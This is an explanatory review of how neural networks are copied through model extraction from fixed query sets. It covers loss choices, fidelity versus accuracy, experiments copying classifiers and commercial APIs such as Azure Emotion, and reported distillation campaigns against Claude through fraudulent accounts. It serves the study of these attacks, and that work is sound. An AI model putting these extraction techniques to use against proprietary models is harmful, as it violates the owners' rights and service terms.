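# Copying a black-box neural network from a fixed set of queries

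## What does it mean to copy a network from a fixed set of queries?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals. For neural networks, the usual method is to train a second network, the substitute network, on the outputs of the first, the target network. Many papers call the target the victim, oracle or teacher, and the substitute the student, knockoff or surrogate. The copier's inputs and the target's outputs together make up the query set. In much of the research, the copier chooses each input based on earlier outputs. In a more restricted setting, all inputs are fixed before the copier sees any output, perhaps because the queries are sent as one batch or because the outputs come from an old log.

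Even this copier can recover the whole model if it is simple enough. Logistic regression turns an input x of d numbers into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the d weights w and the constant β are the only unknowns. Rearranging gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, so every answer gives one linear equation, and d + 1 random inputs will almost always determine the d + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried attacks of this kind on Amazon's machine-learning service, using models in their own accounts as stand-ins for other people's. Copying a digit classifier took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. Networks with hidden layers can't be reduced to linear equations like this, so the copier usually trains a new model on the answers instead.

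### The network and the answers it gives

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, sums the products and adds a constant, its bias. The result, w·x + b, is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. Without that function, the network would reduce to a single linear map. Neurons between the input and output layers are called hidden neurons, and the answer to a query never includes their values. With one hidden layer, the network computes T(x) = A₂ g(A₁x + b₁) + b₂, where the matrices A₁ and A₂ hold the weights, b₁ and b₂ are the biases, and g is the activation function.

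The most common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which is max(0, x). A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, with a kink wherever some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. Smooth functions such as tanh have no kinks. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the smooth function ln(1 + eˣ) + 1/(1 + e^−4x). Its largest target network takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images, and has 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs. The network has 784 × 512 + 512 + 512 × 10 + 10 = 407,050 weights and biases, which is small by current standards.

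A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total: pₖ = e^zₖ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ. How much of this the copier sees depends on the service. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five forms of answer. For a target with three classes and logits (2, 1, 0) they look like this:

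| Form of answer | What the copier reads |
|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 |
| Soft label (all the probabilities) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Top-k scores, with k = 2 | class 1: 0.665; class 2: 0.245 |
| Label and score | class 1: 0.665 |
| Hard label | class 1 |

Almost every step from logits to soft labels to top scores to a hard label loses information. Logits of (3, 2, 1) give the same soft label as (2, 1, 0), because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. With three classes, the third probability can be calculated from the top two because probabilities sum to one, but with a thousand classes the top two don't determine the rest. A hard label shows only which logit was largest. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries with class labels alone as with confidence scores. Commercial services have often returned something between full probabilities and a hard label.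 Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) noted in *How to Steer Your Adversary* that OpenAI's interface and AI21 Studio, another language-model service, returned only the top 2% and 0.03% of the probabilities, respectively.

### The procedure

Copying from a fixed set takes four steps.

1. Fix the inputs x₁, …, x_Q.
2. Send them to the target and store each answer T(xᵢ).
3. Choose an architecture for the substitute S: how many layers, how many neurons in each, which activation function.
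4. Start S from random or pretrained weights and adjust them by gradient descent until S(xᵢ) is close to T(xᵢ) across the query set.

Step 3 depends on what the copy is for. Someone who only wants the behaviour needs a substitute with enough capacity, which need not resemble the target. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, assumed no knowledge of the target's architecture and used a "reasonably complex" image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, report that the usual advice is to choose a substitute with capacity equal to or greater than the target's suspected size. Someone who wants the weights themselves has to choose the substitute more carefully. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, gave the substitute exactly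 the target's architecture, which they assumed the copier knows. Beiser and colleagues trained several substitutes with four times as many hidden neurons as the target, then removed the surplus.

Step 4 needs a measure of mismatch, the loss. If the answers are logits, the natural one is the squared error, averaged over queries:

L = (1/Q) Σᵢ Σₖ (Tₖ(xᵢ) − Sₖ(xᵢ))²

where k runs over the classes. If the answers are soft labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy between the target's probabilities p and the substitute's probabilities q, which for one query is

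H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

For a given p, this is smallest when q equals p. The minimum is the entropy of p rather than zero, so only the excess above it measures the mismatch. As an example, we can compare the target from the table with two candidate substitutes on one query.

| | Logits | Probabilities | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0 | 0.832 |
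| Substitute A | 1, 1, 0 | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Substitute B | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 3 | 0.832 |

The two losses rank the candidates in opposite order. B's logits are all one unit too high, which adds to its squared error, but its cross-entropy is already at its minimum. For A, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is qₖ − pₖ, which gives −0.243, 0.178 and 0.065, so a gradient descent step raises the first logit and lowers the other two.

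With hard labels, the copier can still use cross-entropy by replacing p with (1, 0, 0). B's loss is then −ln 0.665 = 0.408, and it falls as B becomes more confident in the first class. Training on this query therefore makes B more confident than the target, even though B's probabilities already matched the target's exactly.

The procedure is similar to knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a compact network on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Orekondy and colleagues point out that the copier lacks things the developer has: the teacher's logits, the true labels of the data, and usually the teacher's training data.

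### Fixed and adaptive query sets

The learning theory paper *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) defines an algorithm as non-adaptive if its queries cannot depend on earlier answers, so it can ask them all in one parallel step, and as adaptive if they can. An r-round algorithm falls between the two. It sends r batches of queries, and each batch may depend on the answers to earlier batches.

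Suppose the target takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns "yes" if it is above some cut-off. Fifteen evenly spaced inputs, fixed in advance, locate the cut-off to within an interval of 1/16. An adaptive copier who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval can locate it to within 1/32,768 with the same number of queries. But if the target returned its logit, and the logit were a linear function of the input, any two fixed inputs would give the cut-off exactly. So whether adaptivity matters depends partly on how much information each answer gives.

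Most adaptive methods for copying networks work in a loop. In the general process that *PRADA* (2018) sets out, the copier queries a set of seed inputs, trains a substitute, uses it to make new synthetic inputs, queries those, and repeats. The seed inputs alone are a non-adaptive query set. Goldfeder and colleagues keep a population of candidate substitutes, alter random inputs by gradient steps until the candidates' outputs differ as much as possible, and then query those inputs. Other attacks train a query generator on the target's responses, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) observes that these attacks choose inputs and collect answers simultaneously. A non-adaptive attack chooses all its inputs before it collects any answers.

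Fixed sets come in several kinds, which differ in how much the copier has to know about the target.

- The target's own training data, without its labels. Few real copiers have it, and Orekondy and colleagues include it as a reference point.
- Similar data, which shares its subject matter with the training data. Mazeika and colleagues call a copier with such data "distribution-aware". Jagielski and colleagues used 1.3 million public ImageNet photographs to query a target whose owner had trained it on a billion Instagram images.
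- Unrelated data, the lot of the "knowledge-limited" copier. One of Orekondy and colleagues' targets graded eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, and they queried it with general photographs that shared none of its classes.
- Random noise, with every input value drawn independently, usually from a uniform distribution.
- Augmented data, an enlarged version of one of the other sets. Beiser and colleagues turned 60,000 MNIST images into 180,000 by rotating them, flipping them, adding noise to them or stitching patches of several images into a three-by-three grid.

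Query sets that mix several kinds of data are common too. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an experiment where the target was trained on pictures of European pedestrian crossings, and the copiers queried it with ImageNet photographs and pictures of American and Asian crossings.

Often the copier has far more inputs than they can query and must pick a subset. The choice is non-adaptive if it ignores the answers, as when the copier draws at random, or clusters the pool by appearance and takes a few inputs from each cluster. Orekondy and colleagues tested both adaptive and non-adaptive selection on the same pools. Their random strategy drew images without replacement. Their adaptive strategy used the answers to learn which categories of image to draw from next, favouring a category when the target was confident about its images, when the answers were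 varied, or when the substitute still misclassified its images. Most active learning also uses the answers to choose inputs. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) describes the learner as commonly asking for labels on the inputs it is currently most uncertain about. A copier who queries the entire pool and then discards or reweights some of the answers is still non-adaptive, because the answers did not affect which inputs were queried.

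Attacks with the same name can differ in whether their queries are fixed in advance. Mazeika and colleagues ran the Knockoff Nets attack without adaptive querying, drawing queries in random order from a dataset chosen beforehand, because an owner can sometimes detect unusual patterns of queries. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used an attack also called Knockoff Nets, but with adaptive sampling. It also used a simpler attack that queries an auxiliary dataset and trains on the returned probabilities.

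### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues arrange the possible goals in order of strictness. From the easiest to the hardest:

1. Task accuracy: the probability that the substitute's top class is the correct one, over inputs from the task.
2. Fidelity: the probability that the substitute's top class is the same as the target's, right or wrong, over some stated distribution of inputs.
3. Functional equivalence: S(x) = T(x) for every possible input x.
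4. Exact extraction: the same architecture and the same weights.

No set of queries can determine a network's exact weights, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. For example, reordering the hidden neurons changes the weights but not the outputs. Weight recovery can therefore only mean finding the weights up to changes of this kind.

A fidelity figure means little unless we know which distribution of inputs it was measured on. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues reported two error rates, one on test data that resembles the training data and one on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. A substitute can match the original network closely on the test data and poorly on the uniform inputs. A functionally equivalent substitute would have perfect fidelity on both.

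Accuracy and fidelity can differ when the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target classifies eight of ten test images correctly. A substitute that repeats all ten answers has 80% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while one that gets all ten right has 100% accuracy and 80% fidelity. A third might get eight right but miss two images that the target classified correctly. If there are only two classes, it disagrees with the target on four images, so its fidelity is 60% even though its accuracy equals the target's. In general, if the target's accuracy is a and the substitute's is s, fidelity on the same inputs lies between a + s − 1 and 1 − |a − s|. Matching the target's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of high fidelity when the target is mediocre, and strong evidence when the target is nearly always right.

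The kind of copy someone aims for depends on what they want to do with it. Competitors, and customers who want to stop paying for the target, want accuracy and would welcome a copy that corrects the target's errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names those three companies and three more. Attackers who plan further attacks want fidelity, including the target's mistakes, because they can then search the copy freely for spam that the real filter lets through, or for traces of the people in the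 training data. Researchers who study how networks work want the weights, since a copy that behaves like the target may compute its outputs differently. Some neuroscientists share this interest because they often model brain circuits as neural networks, though Beiser and colleagues attach caveats to the analogy.

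## How closely does a substitute match the target when it is trained on the target's own training data?

Researchers train substitutes on the target's own training data to see how good a copy can get when suitable inputs are plentiful. These substitutes agree with their targets on about 77% of test images in one experiment with 100 kinds of object, 93% in one with pictures of clothing and 96% in one with house numbers.

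### Training the same network twice

In the clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the target's training images, architecture and training settings, so only the randomness in training could differ. The images came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures in ten classes. A network starts from random weights, and gradient descent adjusts them after each small random group of images, called a batch. A program draws both the initial weights and the batches using a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Jagielski and colleagues used three seeds for the initial weights and three for the batch order, and trained ten networks with each combination, for a total of 90.

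They measured agreement with the target on ordinary test images, uniform random noise and adversarial examples. The adversarial examples were test images with the brightness of every pixel shifted by 25/255 of the full range, in whichever direction raises the target's error.

| Inputs | Same initial weights and batch order | Same batch order only | Same initial weights only | Neither the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
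| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

On test images, sharing both seeds hardly helped. The only remaining randomness was in the graphics processor, which may add long lists of numbers in a different order each time. Computer arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the order can change the sum. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so these small differences grow until two runs with identical settings end with different weights.

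The target was right on about 90% of test images. Two networks with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on only about 81%, so 93.4% agreement is well above what accuracy alone would produce. Networks trained on the same data tend to fail on the same images. Jagielski and colleagues also ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class. Under the two measures of typicality that worked best, nearly all 90 networks gave the same answer on roughly the most typical half of the images, and agreement fell among the rest.

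Randomness matters because the training images determine how to classify a typical sneaker, but perhaps not a picture halfway between a shirt and a coat. Many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well but differ on such pictures. The random choices in training determine which of these settings gradient descent reaches, so the target and the substitute end up with different ones.

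Jagielski and colleagues concluded that even a substitute trained on the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% fidelity. I read that as the limit of one network and one training recipe, because in the same paper they mention a Fashion-MNIST substitute with 95%. Its fidelity rose to 96.5% when they also trained it to match the target's gradients, meaning how fast the target's answer changes as each pixel changes, but ordinary prediction services don't return gradients.

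### Replacing queries with unlabelled images

The same paper describes two extractions that aimed mainly at accuracy. The larger one is the attack that used ImageNet photographs to copy a network with 193 million weights and biases, trained on Instagram images. Jagielski and colleagues trained some substitutes on the target's answers and, for comparison, others on ImageNet's true labels. The figures below are top-5 figures for their larger substitute, a 200-layer network, and count a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five ranked highest.

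| Images used | Source of labels | Top-5 accuracy | Top-5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | True labels | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| 10% | Target | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| 10% | Target, plus rotation training on the other 90% | 86.17% | 88.16% |
| 100% | True labels | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| 100% | Target | 94.26% | 96.24% |

A network trained only on the true labels, with no queries, agreed with the target 95.11% of the time. Querying the target on all 1.3 million images added 1.13 percentage points. Most of the agreement therefore came from both networks being right, so a fidelity of 96% is much weaker evidence of copying than it seems.

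The rotation training in the third row uses images that the copier has not queried. The substitute gets a second output layer, which predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The copier turned the image and so knows the answer. To predict the rotation well, the network has to learn what objects look like the right way up, and the same internal features help it classify them.

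MixMatch, the method in the other extraction, gets more out of unqueried images. The substitute guesses labels for them and trains on its own guesses together with the target's answers, with some distortion of the images and penalties that keep the guesses in check. The images themselves show which pictures resemble each other, so a few answers are enough to put names to the groups. Jagielski and colleagues tried it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The copier held all the training images and queried a small part of them. The fidelities were:

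| Task | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.48% | 89.87% | 94.71% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 96.38% | 97.45% | 97.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.61% | 73.96% | 87.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 88.79% | 91.39% | 93.99% |

On both tasks, MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000. The substitute can learn about the task from the unqueried images, but not about the target's peculiarities. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 queries, the substitute's accuracy was 93.29% and its fidelity 93.99%, while the target's accuracy was 95.75%. The two networks agree when both are right or both make the same mistake. Both can be right on at most 93.29% of images, so they make the same mistake on at least 0.7%. A similar calculation gives a maximum of about 2.5%. The target was wrong on 4.25% of images, so the substitute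 repeated between about a sixth and three-fifths of the target's mistakes.

### Is the substitute too small, or the wrong kind of network?

If the substitute has the target's architecture, it can copy the target perfectly by having the same weights. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) asked why training does not find those weights or equivalent ones. They studied distillation, so the target provided soft labels, and their main experiments did not use the true labels.

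Stanton and colleagues found low fidelity even when the substitute and target were identical in design, although Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, had concluded that small networks cannot mimic large ones because their capacities do not match. When the target was an ensemble (several networks whose probabilities are averaged), a larger substitute barely improved fidelity. Stanton and colleagues mostly used ResNets, a common family of image networks, and got similar results with the older VGG family. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compared pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found about the same agreement for every pair, although some substitutes gained more accuracy than others.

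Architecture can still make some difference. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, to copy classifiers of indoor scenes. Agreement was 40.22% when the target was a small ResNet and 60.52% when it was another ViT-L/16. The larger target was probably also more accurate, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 targets, using only hard labels. The substitutes reproduced the target's correct answers much better than its errors, so a more accurate target, which makes fewer errors, is easier to match. They advise choosing a substitute based on the difficulty of the data more than the size of the target. A substitute trained from scratch also did better against a target trained from scratch than against a pretrained one.

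### Are there too few inputs?

On an easy task, more inputs can close the gap between substitute and target almost completely. Stanton and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small early network, on 200 MNIST digits, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. They then trained a second network with the same architecture on the first one's answers to the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 697,932 more images from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the two networks agreed on over 99% of test digits, so the substitute had learned nearly all of the target's mistakes.

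The same approach did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Stanton and colleagues used a 56-layer ResNet for both the target and the substitute, and enlarged the training set with images from a generative model. Agreement rose with the number of images but stayed below 80%. They then tried to copy an ensemble of five such networks, using various distortions of the training images. Mixup, which blends two images in random proportions, worked best, with 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for plain flips and crops.

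Both of those figures are for a temperature of 4, meaning that the logits are divided by 4 before the softmax. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1, and 0.419, 0.326 and 0.254 at temperature 4, so the less likely classes count for more in the loss. Raising the temperature adds no inputs but helped about as much as most of the distortions, so Stanton and colleagues doubted that a shortage of inputs was the main problem. They also compared each substitute with one trained to copy a different, independently trained target. The second substitute often agreed with the first target nearly as well as the first substitute did, which again suggests that much of the agreement has little to do with copying.

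*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein et al., 2025) trained each target on 60,000 images from a set of about six million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and trained substitutes on up to 20 times as many images as the target. As the number of queries grew, the substitute's agreement with the target on the queried images and on new test images converged to the same value, which was below 100% even when the substitute was the larger network. The gap between the two agreement rates shrank roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries would roughly halve it.

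This suggests splitting the gap into two parts. More queries will remove the part that comes from having too few inputs, which shrinks as 1/√n, but not the disagreement on the queried images themselves. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they had not tuned their training settings for these networks, which may have affected the level of the plateau.

### Do the training images reveal enough about the target?

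Large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so their answers on those images are nearly the same as the true labels. A substitute trained on such answers learns little more than it would from the labels alone.

Stanton and colleagues split CIFAR-100 in half and trained the targets on one half only. Substitutes trained on queries from the unseen half had higher fidelity but lower accuracy than those trained on queries from the targets' own half. Using queries from both halves gave the best result, with agreement of around 85%.

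Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, measured how much the target's answers improve a substitute's match to the target. They trained substitutes with a loss that gave 90% of the weight to the target's answers and 10% to the true labels. For comparison, they trained networks of the same architecture on the true labels alone, with the images in a different order. All the networks started from the target's initial weights. TinyImageNet, in the table, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

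| Task | Target's accuracy on its training images | Target's test accuracy | Agreement of a separately trained network | Agreement of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 99.985% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 99.98% | 60.5% | 84.7% | 84.9% |
| TinyImageNet, target trained on distorted images | 84.0% | 63.9% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

In the first two rows, the target had memorised its training set, and the substitute gained only 0.3 and 0.2 points over a network trained without the target's answers. In the third row, the target was trained on randomly distorted images and still got many of them wrong, so its answers differed from the labels, and the gain was 6 points. On an audio task, recognising spoken commands, the gain was 3 points.

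Roughly 70% of the gain in the third row was on images that the target got wrong. The substitute's agreement with the target rose by about 12 points on those images, and by much less on the ones the target got right. This is compatible with the finding by Oliynyk and colleagues that substitutes copy correct answers better. Oliynyk and colleagues measured the level of agreement, while Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the increase over a network trained without the target. Any two good networks already agree on most of the correct answers, so the substitute has less to gain there and learns the most from the target's errors.

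### Does training fail to find the copy?

A substitute that disagrees with the target on its own training inputs has an optimisation problem. Stanton and colleagues found substantial disagreement of this kind. With 50,000 synthetic images added to CIFAR-100, the 56-layer substitute matched the target on only 95% of its training images. When they combined rotations, upside-down flips and colour changes, training agreement dropped to 60%. Even so, this combination gave better test agreement than some milder distortions with higher training agreement. A richer query set determines the target's behaviour more fully but is harder to fit.

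In a test of longer training on a smaller 20-layer network, the substitute agreed with its target on 78.95% of the training images after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and 83.3% after 5,000. A different optimiser, Adam, did worse.

The next experiment required access to the target's weights. The substitute started from a blend of λ parts the target's final weights and 1 − λ parts random weights, and was then trained as before. At λ = 0.25 or below, it settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement. So gradient descent could reach a near-perfect solution, but only from a starting point that no copier has. Starting from the target's *initial* weights, which a copier could conceivably guess if the target began from a public model, did not help. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

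Optimisation looks like the larger problem on CIFAR-100, but I don't think that settles the question for other tasks. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, for example, the paper does not report agreement on the training images, so the 6.6% disagreement could come from optimisation, too few inputs or both.

*Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results from long training. The researchers compressed a large ResNet into one that needs about a tenth of the computation. Both networks saw the same random crop of each image, blended with another image by mixup, and training ran for much longer than usual. The small network matched the large one's accuracy on four smaller datasets. On ImageNet it reached 82.31% after 9,600 epochs, against the large network's 83.0%. With the Shampoo optimiser, it reached in 1,200 epochs the accuracy that had taken 4,800 with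 Adam.

A copier would need many queries, because every new crop or blend has to be run through the large network. The crops are random, so the copier could draw them all in advance and keep the query set non-adaptive. But 10,000 epochs on 1,020 flower photographs takes about 10 million queries, and 9,600 epochs on ImageNet takes about 12 billion. When Beyer and colleagues computed the large network's outputs once per image and reused them, as a copier with a limited number of queries would, the small network overfitted. On ImageNet, the overfitting began after 600 epochs.

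Beyer and colleagues also report only accuracy. With accuracies of 82.31% and 83.0%, fidelity could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that accuracy and fidelity rose together as they varied the size of the query set, but the most accurate substitutes in Stanton and colleagues' experiments were often not the most faithful. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between accuracy and fidelity in language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that language models distilled on a very large amount of text did no better than models trained on the same text without distillation.

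### Agreement away from the training data

All of these test figures are for inputs that resemble the training data, so they give little evidence of how closely the substitute matches the target on other inputs. Suppose, for example, that every input has two coordinates and the second is always zero in the data. If the target computes x₁ and the substitute computes x₁ + 5x₂, they agree on all of the data and would agree on any further data of the same kind, but at (1, 1) the target returns 1 and the substitute returns 6.

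Something similar happens in real networks, because the gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value that the weight multiplies. If a corner pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the gradient is always zero and the weight never changes (unless the training method also shrinks all weights over time). The target and the substitute therefore each keep their own random starting value for that weight. This has no effect on ordinary images, but on random noise the pixel is nonzero and contributes differently to the two networks.

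The Fashion-MNIST table is consistent with the general point, since agreement fell from about 93% on test images to between 59% and 66% on noise. Black pixels can't be the main reason for this drop, because substitutes with the target's initial weights but a different batch order did no better on noise than the others. Even 59% may overstate how closely the substitutes match the target, because networks often put most noise images into a few classes, and two networks that favour the same class would agree on noise even if neither had copied the other.

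Adversarial examples stay close to real images, but they are hard to match because the attack pushes them towards or across the target's boundary between classes, and the substitute's boundary is in a slightly different place. The substitute agreed with the target on 65% to 74% of them.

When Stanton and colleagues added noise or unrelated images to the query set, the substitutes agreed less with the target on ordinary test images than substitutes trained with plain flips and crops did.

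High average agreement can hide disagreement about individuals, even on ordinary inputs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* tested this on US census data, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to predict outcomes such as income and employment. The substitutes were trained on people from the same survey who were not in the target's training set. The study made 5,000 variants of each substitute by switching off a random 1% of its neurons, and repeated this at rates up to 10%. Most variants still agreed with the target on more than 90% of people, though the figure was closer to 85% for income under one of the two attacks.

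They then counted the people for whom at least one variant disagreed with the reference model, which came to between 20% and 100%, depending on the task and the rate. One disagreement among 5,000 variants is enough for a person to be counted, so this share would rise with the number of variants even if each one were nearly identical to the reference. The share of people on whom the worst single variant disagreed is more informative. At low rates it was 8% to 10% for income, 4% to 5% for employment and close to zero for whether someone had moved house in the past year.

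## How much can be copied with data the target was not trained on?

People copying a network rarely have its training data, so many researchers have queried their targets with public photographs. Substitutes trained on such photographs have reached 81% to 99% of the target's accuracy, even when few of the photographs showed the things the target classifies. Random noise has worked much less well. Some researchers conclude that almost any large and varied collection of images will work. Others think these collections work only when the target's answers on them happen to reveal how it behaves on its real task.

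### The first copies made with unrelated photographs

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) copied three image classifiers: one that recognised facial expressions, one that sorted photographs into nine kinds of animal and vehicle, and one that detected pedestrian crossings in satellite images. Each target received the same 3.4 million photographs, drawn from ImageNet and from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and returned only hard labels. All the networks had the same design and started from pretrained weights.

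For comparison, they gathered a smaller set of images that did suit each task. The table gives accuracy on the real task, averaged over the classes.

| Training data and labels | Facial expressions | Animals and vehicles | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| Related images, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Related images, target's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
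| Unrelated images, target's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Unrelated, then related images, target's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

On animals and vehicles, the unrelated photographs gave a result four points higher than the related ones. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that there were far more unrelated photographs, 3.4 million against about 269,000. They also weren't entirely unrelated, because ImageNet contains many cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Facial expressions are a cleaner test. On that task, 3.4 million queries gave 83.0%, while the smaller related set gave 82.5% with its true labels and no queries.

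Correia-Silva and colleagues also copied a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API. The 3.4 million queries cost $342 and took almost four days. They report that the substitute reached 97.3% of the service's performance, but the service itself scored only 35.1% on their test faces and the substitute 34.1%. With accuracies that low, the two could agree on anywhere from none to 99% of the test faces. A fixed set of unrelated images can also reveal very little about part of the target's behaviour. The service answered "contempt" for fewer than 60 of the photographs, so the researchers dropped that class.

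Orekondy and colleagues used far fewer queries and harder tasks. Their four targets classified 256 kinds of object, 200 species of bird, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. Under their random strategy, the copier drew 60,000 images from a pool and received soft labels. The three pools were ImageNet, with 1.2 million images; 550,000 Flickr photographs from OpenImages; and a pool of 2.2 million images that merged these two with the training images of all four targets. Both target and substitute were 34-layer ResNets that started from ImageNet weights. The last four columns of the table give the substitute's accuracy for each query set, with the fraction of the target's accuracy in brackets.

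| Target's task | Classes shared with ImageNet | Classes shared with OpenImages | Target's accuracy | Queries: target's training images | Queries: merged pool | Queries: ImageNet | Queries: OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 42% | 44% | 78.8% | 82.6% (1.05) | 76.6% (0.97) | 75.4% (0.96) | 73.6% (0.93) |
| Birds | 1% | 0.5% | 76.5% | 70.3% (0.92) | 68.3% (0.89) | 68.0% (0.89) | 65.6% (0.86) |
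| Indoor scenes | 15% | 6% | 74.9% | 74.4% (0.99) | 68.3% (0.91) | 66.5% (0.89) | 69.9% (0.93) |
| Eye disease | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% (0.93) | 48.9% (0.84) | 47.7% (0.82) | 47.0% (0.81) |

The most striking result is for the bird classifier, where 60,000 ImageNet photographs did almost as well as the target's own training set of about 6,000, although ImageNet shares only 1% of the target's classes by name. The two datasets are more closely related than that 1% suggests, because ImageNet contains other birds. When Orekondy and colleagues used an adaptive strategy to choose which categories to query, it mostly selected birds and other animals.

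The fractions in brackets overstate how well the eye-disease copy does. The test set has equal numbers of each grade, so guessing scores 20%. The target scores 38.1 points above guessing and the ImageNet substitute scores 27.7 points above it, or 73% of the target's gain. Given the accuracies of the bird copy and its target, the copy's fidelity could be anywhere from 44.5% to 91.5%.

Orekondy and colleagues then copied a commercial service that reports facial characteristics, using about $30 of queries, and reached 76% to 82% of its performance. The service returns nothing for a picture without a face, so both of their query sets consisted of faces. Someone copying such a service needs to know at least what the pictures should show.

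### Why a picture of something else is informative

Part of the explanation is in the last layer. A 34-layer ResNet turns each image x into 512 numbers, its features φ(x), and the last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of these features plus a bias. Suppose that the substitute already has the target's features and lacks only the last layer. Then, for each class j,

ln(pⱼ/p₁) = (wⱼ − w₁)·φ(x) + (βⱼ − β₁)

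This is the logistic regression equation again, with 513 unknowns per class. Each soft label gives one equation for every class, so any 513 images with sufficiently different features determine the whole layer, whether or not they show birds.

Real targets fit this picture only loosely, because training usually changes the features too. But a target and a substitute that both start from ImageNet weights begin with the same features. This may explain why *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-test of Knockoff Nets, found pretrained targets easier to copy than targets trained from scratch.

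Pretraining helps the substitute most when queries are few. Oliynyk and colleagues queried a CIFAR-10 target with images from CIFAR-10. With 1,000 queries, a pretrained 18-layer ResNet reached 82.5% fidelity, while a smaller network trained from scratch reached 51.0%. With 45,000 queries, they reached 93.4% and 91.4%. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison is rough.

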